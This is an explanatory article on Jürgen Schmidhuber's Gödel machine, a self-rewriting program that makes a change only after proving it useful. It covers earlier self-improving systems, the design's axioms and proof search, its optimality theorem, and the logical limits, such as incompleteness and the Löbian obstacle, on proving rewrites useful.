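# Schmidhuber's Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself only after proving the change useful

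## Self-improving programs before the Gödel machine, 1987 to 2002

A Gödel machine is a design for a computer program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that approves rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility, a formal measure of how well it will do over the rest of its run. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, published the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003). He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

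The Gödel machine belongs to research on recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves the machinery that produces its later improvements. A related term in machine learning is meta-learning, or learning to learn. An ordinary learning program changes with experience but keeps the learning method a human wrote, whereas a meta-learner changes that method too. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, reserves the term for systems that combine code that can modify itself in any computable way with a framework that keeps only the useful modifications. Deciding which modifications are useful is much harder than writing self-modifying code, and Schmidhuber's successive designs differ mainly in how they do this.

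The statistician I. J. Good had argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He gave no algorithm for such a machine, but looked for guidance in a theory of how groups of brain cells embody memory and meaning.

### The 1987 thesis and the claim to priority

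In his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary Principles in Self-Referential Learning*, Schmidhuber assumed that no small set of fixed algorithms captures all of learning. A system should therefore treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies that solve it. It should also work on improving how it improves those strategies.

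One of the thesis's methods, which Schmidhuber called meta-evolution, builds on genetic programming, in which a computer maintains a population of programs, produces variants by mutation and recombination, scores the variants on a task and keeps the better ones. A human normally writes the routine that produces the variants, but Schmidhuber treated it as another program to evolve. A second level of genetic programming evolves these routines, a third evolves the routines that vary them, and so on, with no fixed top level.

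The thesis also introduced Prototypical Self-Referential Associating Learning Mechanisms, or PSALMs. These use reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards and tries to maximize their total. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2004) describes the thesis as combining self-reference with the learning economies of computer scientist John Holland. In such an economy, the parts of a program pass reward back to the parts that acted before them, so that some of the final reward reaches the steps that made it possible.

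Very little of this ran on a computer. The thesis's abstract reports only one implementation, a simple self-referential language that could extend itself and that Schmidhuber put under pressure to organise itself. He wrote that the few results did not show concrete cases of self-reference, and he thought the available machines were clearly too weak to make such cases likely within a reasonable time. He offered the thesis more as inspiration than as practical guidance.

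In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) claims that the thesis contained "the first concrete RSI algorithms". Schmidhuber (2017) had already called it the first concrete design of a recursively self-improving AI in slides. The claim is fair when the thesis is compared with Good's work, but harder to judge when it is compared with EURISKO. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University conceived that program in 1976, and Schmidhuber cites it in the thesis as a source of ideas.

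EURISKO stored its heuristics, or rules of thumb, in the same format as its other concepts, so that heuristics could examine, alter and create other heuristics. Lenat reported in *EURISKO* (1983) that in about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, the program considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. It also designed the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982.

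Lenat reported that letting EURISKO modify its own control code always produced bugs. During the fleet-design runs, he reviewed the output about every 12 hours, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited the win about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to EURISKO. Schmidhuber emphasized this human share, calling Lenat's system "human-assisted, non-autonomous". The description is accurate, but it does not settle who came first, because Lenat had a running program that improved some of its own rules with daily help, while Schmidhuber had not demonstrated that his procedure, which was meant to run without help at every level, worked.

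### The success-story algorithm

A change to a learning method is hard to judge because its benefit comes late, through other changes that it makes possible. Schmidhuber worked on this problem from 1994 on. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997) describe the resulting method in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*. They say that no earlier approach, including Lenat's, had judged changes by their long-term effect on the rate of reward.

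The learner has a single life in which the clock never restarts, and time spent learning counts as much as time spent acting. Its policy is the modifiable part that sets the probabilities of its actions, and some of those actions change the policy.

1. The learner acts according to its policy. Just before an action changes the policy, the algorithm saves the old values of the affected parts on a stack.
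2. Now and then, at moments that the policy can influence, the algorithm evaluates the changes. It computes the average reward per time step since the latest checkpoint and compares it with the average since the checkpoint before that, or since the start of life if there is none.
3. If the average since the latest checkpoint is higher, the changes stand, and the algorithm adds a new checkpoint consisting of the current time and the total reward so far.
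4. If it is not higher, the algorithm restores the policy as it stood at the latest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint, and repeats the comparison one level down.

Write R(t) for the total reward up to time t, and t₁, t₂, …, tₖ for the surviving checkpoints from oldest to newest. After every evaluation the following holds:

R(t) / t < (R(t) − R(t₁)) / (t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂)) / (t − t₂) < … < (R(t) − R(tₖ)) / (t − tₖ)

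Each surviving checkpoint thus marks the start of a lasting acceleration in reward.

Suppose a learner has collected 130 units of reward by step 1,000, having collected 40 by a checkpoint at step 400 and 104 by another at step 800. Its average reward per step is 0.13 over its whole life, 90/600 = 0.15 since step 400, and 26/200 = 0.13 since step 800. Because the average since step 800 is lower than the average since step 400, the algorithm undoes every change made since step 800. It keeps the changes made between steps 400 and 800 because the average since step 400 is higher than the lifetime average. If the learner had collected 140 units instead, the averages would have risen from 0.14 to about 0.167 to 0.18, and the algorithm would have kept every change.

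The average since a checkpoint includes all the reward from later changes, so an early change that only improved how the learner learns gets credit for what followed. But every comparison rests on a single history, and a lucky run of rewards can protect a useless change for a while. The method also doesn't guarantee the best policy or any particular speed of improvement, since a learner that never changes its policy trivially satisfies the criterion.

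Schmidhuber and colleagues built the policy from a small assembler-like language so that it could rewrite itself. Each cell of the program holds probabilities for the instructions that might appear there, and one instruction raises a chosen probability by 15 percent. A sequence containing that instruction changes the odds of future sequences, including self-modifying ones. The policy could not change the stack or the comparison rule and could affect only when an evaluation took place.

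They tested this learner on five arithmetic functions of rising difficulty, from x + y up to (x + y − z)⁸. In each trial the learner received random numbers as inputs and earned a reward of 1 if the value in a designated memory cell was within 0.0001 of the right answer. Harder functions replaced easier ones as it earned rewards faster. After about 100 million trials the learner computed the hardest function almost perfectly, whereas random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials. It had made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 survived. Early on, it made self-modifying instructions far more frequent, and near the end, with little left to learn, it made them rarer again. The billionfold gain over random search overstates what self-modification contributed, since the random searcher had no easier functions to practise on.

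In a further experiment, two such agents shared a world of 600 by 500 pixels and had to find keys and open doors for each other. The average time to reach the goal fell by a factor of 60 over 130,000 trials.

These programs collect evidence about a change only after making it. A harmful change therefore reduces reward until the next evaluation, and a change that survives may not be the best one available. Schmidhuber says he designed the Gödel machine because earlier methods did not guarantee optimal self-improvement. The Gödel machine must prove that a change is useful before making it.

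### Optimal search by a fixed searcher

Another line of work, which the mathematician Leonid Levin began in 1973, already had guarantees of optimality. His universal search applies to problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It gives every possible program q a probability P(q), usually higher for shorter programs, and sets a time limit T. It runs each program for at most P(q) × T steps and checks the output. If no program succeeds, it doubles T and starts again.

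Suppose some unknown program p solves problems of size n in f(n) steps. Universal search will then solve them in at most a constant times f(n) steps, where the constant is roughly 1/P(p). Computer scientists write this bound as O(f(n)), and a method is O()-optimal if it is as fast as the best method up to a constant factor. The constant does not grow with n, but it may be enormous. For a 100-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it is about 10³⁰.

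The search can be practical when a short program solves the problem. Schmidhuber and colleagues ran a restricted version on a maze with 952 free squares. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked or a square to its left or right was free. After about 97 million steps of computation, the search found a four-instruction program that followed a shortest path of 127 steps. Random search and two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed to solve the maze within a billion steps when they also had only partial information about their position.

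The same researchers then made the search adaptive by raising the probability of instructions that had appeared in earlier solutions. On a series of increasingly distant goals in a smaller maze, this search took 1.82 million steps in total. With the success-story algorithm added to undo harmful adjustments, it took 873,000. This comparison is clearer evidence for the algorithm than the arithmetic experiment, because the two learners faced the same tasks and differed mainly in whether they could undo their changes.

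Universal search has to run a candidate program to find out whether it works. In reinforcement learning, the value of a behavior may depend on the learner's whole life, so, as Schmidhuber points out, fully testing one candidate would leave no time to use the result. Such a learner has to reason about programs it has not run.

Marcus Hutter, also at IDSIA, had brought proofs into the search for this kind of reason. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, constructs a method, later known as HSEARCH, that runs three processes side by side. One process, with 10 percent of the computing time, goes through all proofs in order of length and lists every program that provably solves the problem within a provable time bound. Another 10 percent goes to calculating what those bounds amount to for the input at hand. The remaining 80 percent goes to running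 the program with the best bound found so far. Hutter proved that, for any program with a provable time bound t(x) on input x,

running time of HSEARCH ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × s(x) + c

where s(x) is the time needed to calculate the bound, and d and c do not depend on x. The factor of 5 is remarkably small, and the method needs no quick way of checking solutions. The cost sits in c, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof that HSEARCH has to find. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c has more than 300 digits. Hutter himself called his bounds on the constants "tremendous".

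Hutter had also proposed an ideal reinforcement learner, AIXI. It considers all computable environments that fit its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can carry out this calculation in full, so *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) gives a bounded version, AIXI(t,l), which considers only programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps per decision. Before acting, it examines every proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their future reward. At each decision it runs them all and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter showed that AIXI(t,l) is superior to any other agent within the limits t and l, but it takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps per decision. An agent that matched every rival while staying within t steps itself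 would be better still, but it may not exist, according to Hutter's later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

Schmidhuber objected that the search procedure in all these systems is fixed. Universal search never revises its schedule, and the proof searchers in HSEARCH and AIXI(t,l) go through proofs in the same brute-force order regardless of what they have already found, so none of these systems reduces its initial slowdown. O() notation hides this slowdown because it omits constants, but Schmidhuber put the typical slowdown far above 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* he remarked that constants beyond 2⁵⁰⁰ make no sense within this universe, and that the last runner in an Olympic 100-metre final may also be only a constant factor slower than the winner.

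That paper presents his own 2002 attempt to reduce the constants through experience. The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, spends half of its search time on programs that begin with its most recent successful program, and it lets programs change the probabilities that guide the rest of the search. After training on a simpler task, it solved the 30-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a billion moves, and reusing its earlier solutions sped up part of the search a thousandfold. But OOPS judges programs by running them, so it does not apply directly to reinforcement learning. Its outer search procedure is also fixed. A learner without these two restrictions would have to reason by proof and be able to rewrite its own proof searcher.

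## The 2003 design and how it works

Any ordinary computer can become a Gödel machine with suitable software. In the Serious Science lecture *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber says such a machine is no more powerful computationally than a traditional computer. The novelty is in the starting program, which contains a formal description of the hardware, the goal and the program itself, and a procedure that searches for provably useful changes to any part of the program. Schmidhuber revised the technical report on the design until December 2006.

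### The machine and its goal

The machine has a single life of T time steps, or cycles, and may not know T in advance. Its state at cycle t, written s(t), is one long string of bits that holds everything in the computer, including all programs, data and temporary results. The environment has its own state, Env(t), which the machine may know only in part. A fixed rule F, built into the hardware, produces each new state from the one before:

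s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

Within the bit string, the variable time holds the number of the current cycle, x holds the latest input from the environment, y holds the output (such as a robot's motor commands), and p holds the software. The initial software, p(1), has two parts that take turns on the processor. One is a problem solver, e, which deals with the environment and earns reward. It can be any existing method, such as Q-learning, which Schmidhuber suggests in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*. The other is the proof searcher. The solver gets a fixed share of the time, and the searcher gets the rest. In an interview, Muehlhauser's *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink, who worked on an implementation in Schmidhuber's group, counts the scheduler that divides the time as a third part. The searcher can rewrite the scheduler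 too.

Three more variables connect the proof search to rewriting. The variable proof holds the proof under construction, and switchprog holds a candidate program that would carry out a rewrite. The single bit switchbit starts at 0. Whatever the rewrite, the machine makes it only if switchbit is set to 1, which begins an unstoppable transfer of control to switchprog.

The goal takes the form of a utility function. Schmidhuber's standard example is the reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

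u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r(τ) is the reward that arrives at cycle τ. The sum runs from the current cycle to the last one, so past rewards do not count, and actions that lengthen the machine's life can raise the total. E_μ is the expected value, the average over all possible futures weighted by their probabilities under a distribution μ. The machine may not know μ, but its axioms limit μ to a set of possible distributions. The vertical bar means "given", so the expectation is calculated from the present state of the machine and its environment.

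One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that burns at least a litre of gasoline per hour and must find hidden fuel depots. Its reward is proportional to how long it lives. It dies after 100 years at most, or earlier if it runs out of gasoline or falls off a cliff. Another is a machine that must prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes). Its reward is 1/t, where t is the time it takes to produce and verify the proof. A designer could also choose a utility function based on the worst case or on reward per unit of time, as long as a formal language can express it.

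### The axioms

The machine reasons from an axiom system that is itself part of p(1). It has six kinds of axiom:

- Hardware axioms specify how each cycle changes the state. One might state that the instruction pointer, a 64-bit number that marks the next instruction, goes up by one each cycle unless the program orders a jump or the number overflows.
- Reward axioms fix the cost of every computation and physical action, and the value of certain inputs. An example in Schmidhuber (2009), *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits both equal 1.
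- Environment axioms restrict how the surroundings may respond to the machine's outputs. They can be very weak, such as the assumption that some computable probability distribution generates the inputs, or strong enough to make every input predictable.
- Uncertainty axioms supply arithmetic, calculus, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols. With them the machine can prove, for instance, that a certain input will probably arrive within a given number of cycles.
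- Initial state axioms give the contents of the memory at cycle 1, including the initial software.
- Utility axioms define the function u.

Only the environment axioms require a guess about the outside world, and even they need not identify the environment. For the gasoline robot, Schmidhuber assumes only that hard-to-compute environments are unlikely. Probabilities also allow for unreliable hardware, in which case a proof would establish how likely a statement is to be true.

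### Self-description without circularity

The initial state axioms describe the software and are also part of it. Schmidhuber argues that this need not lead to an infinite regress of descriptions within descriptions, because software may include a program that can print the software. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, note that a finite string cannot contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part. It can, however, contain instructions for producing such a copy.

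Programmers call a program that prints its own text a quine. Here is one in the Python language, slightly shortened from an example by Zhang and colleagues:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The first half stores a template under the name c. The second half inserts a quoted copy of the template at %r, turns the double percent sign into a single one, and prints the result. The output matches the program character for character. The program avoids an infinite regress because it uses the one stored template both as the pattern and as the text inserted into it.

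This example follows from a general result, the recursion theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. For any computable procedure f that turns programs into programs, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). If f turns each program into one that prints the original program's text, then e prints its own text.

A Gödel machine can use the same method because it computes each axiom on request and so needs no finished list. A compact generator can therefore supply statements about any part of the initial memory, including the part that contains the generator. The machine can also read its own code directly from memory. Schmidhuber does not require a complete description of the initial state, since many theorems about the machine's behavior hold without one.

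Schmidhuber took from Gödel the idea of putting statements and the things they describe into one code. Gödel's 1931 proof assigned numbers to the formulas and proofs of a formal system. In modern versions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* explains, a mechanical routine does this. A claim about formulas then becomes a claim about numbers, which the system can express. For any property A that the system can express, one can construct a sentence D that the system proves equivalent to "the code number of D has property A". Gödel chose A to mean "is the number of an unprovable formula", which gave him a sentence that asserts its own unprovability.

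In a Gödel machine, programs, axioms and proofs are all strings of bits in the same memory. The proof searcher is stored there too, so it can derive theorems about what will happen to its own bits. Gödel used self-reference to find a limit of formal systems, whereas Schmidhuber uses it to let a program calculate the consequences of replacing itself. This requires statements about the machine's future performance, but none that deny their own provability.

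### From a proof to a rewrite

The searcher does not write proofs directly. It tests proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs, and a short technique with a loop can output a very long proof. Besides ordinary arithmetic and function definitions, a technique can use six special instructions:

- get-axiom(n) adds the nth axiom to the current proof.
- apply-rule(k, m, n) applies the kth rule of inference to the mth and nth theorems in the proof and adds the result. If the rule does not fit, the machine interrupts the technique.
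- delete-theorem(m) removes a theorem to free memory. Later steps can then no longer use it.
- set-switchprog(m, n) copies a stretch of the technique's working memory into switchprog, making it the candidate rewrite.
- state2theorem(m, n) reads bits m to n of the current state and adds a theorem recording what they were at that time.
- check() tests whether the proof has reached its goal and, if so, starts the rewrite.

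No other instruction can alter the proof, so every step a technique adds must follow from the axioms or from an observation. The machine never has to go back and verify a long proof, and check() only has to examine the last theorem.

The instruction state2theorem lets a proof use the contents of the machine's memory as facts. For example, a proof can use the stored result of a program the machine has run, which is sometimes faster than deriving that result from the axioms. Inputs can enter a proof in the same way. If the axioms state that suitably marked inputs can be trusted, a teacher can supply theorems. Schmidhuber calls such help potentially dangerous but says it can greatly speed up the search. Reading a fast-changing part of memory, such as the instruction pointer, may change it, so state2theorem first checks whether the requested bits would stay the same while it reads them, and does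 nothing if they might not.

Every proof technique aims at a target theorem, which has the form

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The symbol ⊕ means that switchbit is assumed to have the value shown, with the state at time t₁ otherwise unchanged. The left side is the utility of switching to the current switchprog at t₁. The right side is the utility of keeping the present software, which will continue to search for other rewrites. The optimality theorem depends on this continued search. A proof only needs to show which side is larger, so neither utility has to be calculated exactly.

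The time t₁ lies in the future because proving and checking take time. A theorem about the state at the moment the proof began would be out of date by the time the proof was finished. Suppose that a technique finds a way to double the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines, which Schmidhuber gives as an example of a change whose value may be easy to prove. The rewrite would go as follows:

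1. The searcher starts the technique with an empty proof and an empty working memory.
2. The technique writes code that would replace the slow subroutine, and copies the code into switchprog.
3. Using axioms and observations, it proves a prediction about the machine at some time t₁ shortly ahead. The prediction might be that switchprog will still contain this code and that p will still be the initial software. It leaves the value of switchbit open.
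4. It proves that if the prediction holds, the target theorem holds as well. One more application of a rule of inference gives the target theorem itself.
5. The technique calls check(), which recognises the form of the last theorem and tests whether there is enough time to set switchbit before t₁. If there is not, check() ends without effect.
6. If there is enough time, check() sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and transfers control to switchprog.
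7. The new code replaces the subroutine. It may then reset switchbit and return control to the proof searcher, which resumes where it left off.

Because the utility function counts only the remaining life, a rewrite worth making early may not be worth making later. Suppose a solver earns 0.2 units of reward per cycle and no other rewrite is expected. A candidate rewrite takes 50 cycles to install, during which the machine earns nothing, and then raises the rate to 0.25. With 1,000 cycles left, switching earns 950 × 0.25 = 237.5 units, while keeping the current solver earns 200. With 200 cycles left, switching earns 37.5 units and keeping the current solver earns 40. The rewrite is useful only if more than 250 cycles remain, so a proof that it is useful has to include a bound on the remaining life.

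### The initial search for proofs

The design works with any initial proof searcher. Schmidhuber describes one in detail, Bias-Optimal Proof Search (BIOPS), which applies universal search to proof techniques. The "bias" is the initial probability P(w) of each technique w.

BIOPS works in phases numbered i = 1, 2, 3, … In phase i, it runs every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ, and stops each one after 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. It records each technique's changes to working memory and undoes them before starting the next one. A technique can end this routine only by calling check() with a valid target theorem.

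Suppose a technique w can find a proof of difficulty k in at most f(k) steps, no matter when it starts. The starting time matters because a technique that reads inputs or other changing parts of memory may produce different proofs at different times. BIOPS runs w for long enough in the first phase i where 2ⁱ × P(w) is at least f(k). The time limits double with each phase, so 2ⁱ is less than 2 × f(k)/P(w) in that phase. The probabilities of all techniques add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and all phases up to and including it take less than twice as many. The total is therefore less than 4 × f(k)/P(w) steps, plus the time spent undoing changes, which is at most about the same.

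The search thus takes O(f(k)/P(w)) steps. Schmidhuber states the bound as O(f(k)) in his theorem because P(w) does not depend on k. The omitted constant factor, roughly 1/P(w), grows very quickly with the length of the technique.

In a language with 10 equally likely instructions, a technique that is 12 instructions long has a probability of 10⁻¹². If it needs 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the search takes about 1,000 × 10¹² = 10¹⁵ steps, or about 12 days on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. Each extra instruction multiplies the search time by ten, so a technique of 20 instructions with the same running time would take about 10²³ steps, or 3 million years.

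BIOPS still has an advantage over searchers that go through all proofs in order of length, such as the one in AIXI(t,l), because it finds a million-line proof early if a short program can generate it. It can also learn from success, as OOPS does. If the first rewrite keeps the searcher, the technique that worked is kept too, and later techniques can copy it or call it as a subroutine. Neither advantage helps much with the first proof if every technique that produces it is long.

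The machine may also rewrite BIOPS. Searching uses up part of the machine's life, so a rewrite that made the search a thousand times faster could raise utility enormously, even though it would leave the O() bound unchanged. But the machine must first use the slow searcher to prove that the rewrite is useful.

### What the machine may rewrite

A switchprog can change anything in the state except what the hardware or the environment controls directly, such as the clock and the inputs. The simplest rewrites alter the solver or change how time is divided between it and the proof searcher. For example, the machine might prove that its solver should run experiments to learn more about the environment, because the expected gain outweighs the loss.

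Schmidhuber expects limited changes to be easier to justify than complete ones. He imagines an agent at 8 p.m. with an empty fridge and shops that close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it should be able to prove that leaving now is better than going hungry. It can make that small change to its plans at once and leave the rest for later.

The proof searcher can change the order in which it tries techniques, or replace its slower subroutines. The machine can also delete the proof searcher. If the best possible behavior is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible forever, searching for proofs wastes time, and the machine may remove most of its own software. The machine may also extend its hardware. For example, a machine with a life of 100 years might prove that it should spend 10 of them building a faster computer.

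The machine can also change its axioms. It could add theorems it has already derived from them, so that it doesn't have to prove them again. Zhang and colleagues point out that the axioms are stored in the part of memory that the machine can rewrite, so only the proof requirement protects them. The same is true of any rule a designer writes into the software, including a rule against changing some other part.

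The machine may replace its utility function, and with it the form of the target theorem, only if the new version is provably better according to the old one. Suppose a candidate function gave the highest possible score for doing nothing. A machine that adopted it would stop working and, in most environments, earn less reward. The machine would reject this candidate because the target theorem uses the present function to evaluate that outcome. It could accept a simpler formula that led to the same choices with less computation.

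## What the optimality theorem guarantees, and the limits of proof

### The global optimality theorem

A Gödel machine makes a rewrite as soon as it has proved the target theorem for it. Schmidhuber's main theorem about the design, Theorem 4.1, is meant to show that settling for a small gain does not make the machine lose a larger one it would have found later. The theorem assumes that the formal language can express the utility function and that the axiom system is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine runs a switchprog after proving the target theorem, starting that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal.

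The proof is short. At time t₁ the machine can either run the current switchprog or keep searching. If it keeps searching, it will do whatever its current software would do for the rest of its lifetime, including running any better switchprog it finds later. The utility of continuing already includes the gains from those later rewrites. If those gains made waiting the better choice, the target theorem would be false, and Schmidhuber argues that the searcher could not have proved it.

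Suppose a machine runs for 1,000,000 steps, and its solver earns 1 unit of reward every 10 steps. At step 200,000 it evaluates rewrite A, which would earn 1 unit every 5 steps. If the machine continued unchanged, its searcher would find rewrite B at step 500,000, which would earn 1 unit every 2 steps. Each rewrite takes 1,000 steps to install, and the machine earns nothing during installation.

| Choice at step 200,000 | Reward from then on |
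|---|---|
| Continue, then install B at step 500,000 | 300,000/10 + 499,000/2 = 279,500 |
| Install A and delete the searcher | 799,000/5 = 159,800 |
| Install A, keep the searcher, then install B at step 500,000 | 299,000/5 + 499,000/2 = 309,300 |

A greedy machine would compare A with the present solver alone, which would earn 80,000 in the remaining time, and would accept A even if A deleted the searcher. A Gödel machine would reject that version of A, because deleting the searcher means losing B. It could accept the version that keeps the searcher, as long as A doesn't slow the search too much. If A delayed B from step 500,000 to later than about step 599,000, continuing unchanged would be better.

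At step 200,000 the machine has no information about B, but any proof in favor of A must bound how much the machine could gain by continuing to search. This makes target theorems much harder to prove than a theorem that only compares two solvers.

The optimality theorem applies only to rewrites that the machine actually makes. A machine that never proves a target theorem satisfies the optimality theorem trivially, even though its proof search has taken time that its solver could have used. The optimality theorem also doesn't compare the new program with all possible programs. A program that earned 1 unit at every step wouldn't affect the comparison if this searcher would never prove its value. The utilities are also only as accurate as the axioms. If the environment axioms wrongly imply that A will double the rate of reward, the machine can prove that A is useful, install it and earn less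 than before.

### Why consistency is not enough

The last step of the proof assumes that the system cannot prove a false target theorem. This holds if the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Consistency is not enough, because a consistent system can prove a false statement as long as it doesn't also prove its negation.

Arithmetic provides a standard example. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the false axiom "the original system contains a contradiction" therefore doesn't create a contradiction. A machine that reasoned from the enlarged system could prove that a search through the original system's proofs will eventually find a proof of 0 = 1, although the search would never end.

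Consistency gives a stronger guarantee when the target theorem reduces to a finite calculation. If the axioms fix the length of the machine's life and let the system compute every probability and reward exactly, the system can in principle calculate both utilities. It could then disprove any false target theorem, so a consistent system would not also prove it. But the axioms must still describe the real hardware and environment correctly.

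Observations can also make a consistent system inconsistent, because state2theorem turns inputs into theorems. Suppose the axioms imply that a certain input bit will be 1, but it turns out to be 0. The machine can then derive a contradiction, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, including a target theorem for any switchprog. Schmidhuber points out that predictions with a probability below 1 need not cause contradictions when they fail.

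Fallenstein and Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014) analyzes a similar design and bases that design's guarantee on soundness. Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless repeat the weaker assumption that the axioms are consistent when they extend the optimality theorem to a class of programs that make the same rewrites as Gödel machines.

### Useful rewrites that the machine cannot prove useful

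Even with sound axioms and unlimited time, a Gödel machine has to ignore some useful rewrites. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. The statement that a particular rewrite is useful may be one of them. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can even construct environments and utility functions for which the machine will never prove any target theorem.

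Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. So no general test can determine whether a program's behavior is good enough. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, from 1967, shows that some computable functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another is far faster on all but finitely many inputs.

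Schmidhuber replies that these results depend on infinitely many cases, whereas a machine with a finite life deals with a limited number of events. Blum's faster program, for instance, might be slower on every input that the machine will ever receive. Rice's theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial solver is AIXI(t,l), which goes through a vast number of proofs before it first acts. If repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward in the machine's environment, a short proof could show that it is better to interrupt this preparation and start pressing.

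Schmidhuber also argues that humans cannot do much either if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. This is true of mathematicians looking for a proof. But engineers often adopt changes that they have tested but not proved useful, as the success-story algorithm does, so a system may still be able to improve without such a proof.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes more exactly what a machine loses by requiring proof. In its simplest model, a program scores 1 if it halts with output 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate is a procedure that always decides whether to accept a proposed replacement for a program. The paper proves that no gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. For any gate, it constructs a program q, proposed as the replacement for a program that scores 0. When run, q runs the gate on this same proposal. If the gate accepts,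 q outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a program that is no better, and if the gate rejects, q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

A Gödel machine avoids accepting false improvements, but it also misses true ones. Moser and colleagues show that any gate relying on a fixed, sound proof system misses infinitely many. For example, a replacement that immediately outputs 1 is an improvement on exactly those programs that never output 1, including some that run forever. A computer could go through all proofs in order and list every program that the gate would allow this replacement to replace. If the list missed only finitely many of the programs that never output 1, adding them by hand would complete it. A computer can also list the programs that do output 1, by running all programs in parallel. It could then find out whether any given program ever outputs 1 by waiting to see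 which list the program appears on. This would solve a version of Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

Letting the machine strengthen its own axioms doesn't avoid this result, because a computer could simulate those changes too and list everything the machine would accept. Outside help might avoid it, since Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover gates that consult a human.

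Schmidhuber's reply about finite lifetimes partly answers the argument, which depends on programs that may run forever. If only the first T steps count, a gate can run both programs for T steps and compare their scores. Moser and colleagues prove that checking a finite set of proposals this way never accepts one that fails to improve the bounded score, and finds one that improves it if the set contains any. For expected reward in an interactive environment, they also require finitely many actions and observations, computable rational probabilities and rewards, and a limit on the agent's computation per step.

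But the gate must be able to calculate T in advance, and a Gödel machine's lifetime may be unknown. The exhaustive check also takes longer than T steps, so a machine that runs for only T steps cannot use it to evaluate its own rewrites. It needs proofs short enough to find in time. So even when a finite lifetime makes the value of every rewrite decidable in principle, the machine may still be unable to prove most rewrites useful.

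### The Löbian obstacle

Recursive self-improvement depends on rewrites of the proof searcher, and these face another difficulty. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. The notation □A means "the system proves A". Löb's theorem is that if a system containing arithmetic proves □A → A ("if A is provable, A is true"), then it already proves A.

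The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a system S proves □A → A, and add to S the assumption that A is false. The enlarged system can prove that S doesn't prove A. But if S doesn't prove A, adding "A is false" to S causes no contradiction. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since assuming that A is false leads to a contradiction, S proves A. A system that could prove □A → A for every statement A would thus prove every statement, including false ones.

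Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes a machine that may act only after verifying a statement. The machine builds an assistant that searches for a proof in the same formal system. When the assistant reports success, the machine can conclude that the statement is provable, but not that it is true. It has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed.

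A Gödel machine that changes its searcher has the same problem with proofs that don't exist yet. Suppose it considers replacing itself with a machine that uses the same axioms but tries proof techniques in a slightly better order. The benefit comes from the rewrites the new machine will make later. By examining the new code, the old machine can prove that the new one will make each rewrite only after proving it useful. But as Fallenstein and Soares point out, the old machine cannot prove that the new machine's proof system is consistent, because both machines use the same system. It therefore has no general way to get from "the new machine will have proved this rewrite useful" to "this rewrite will be useful".

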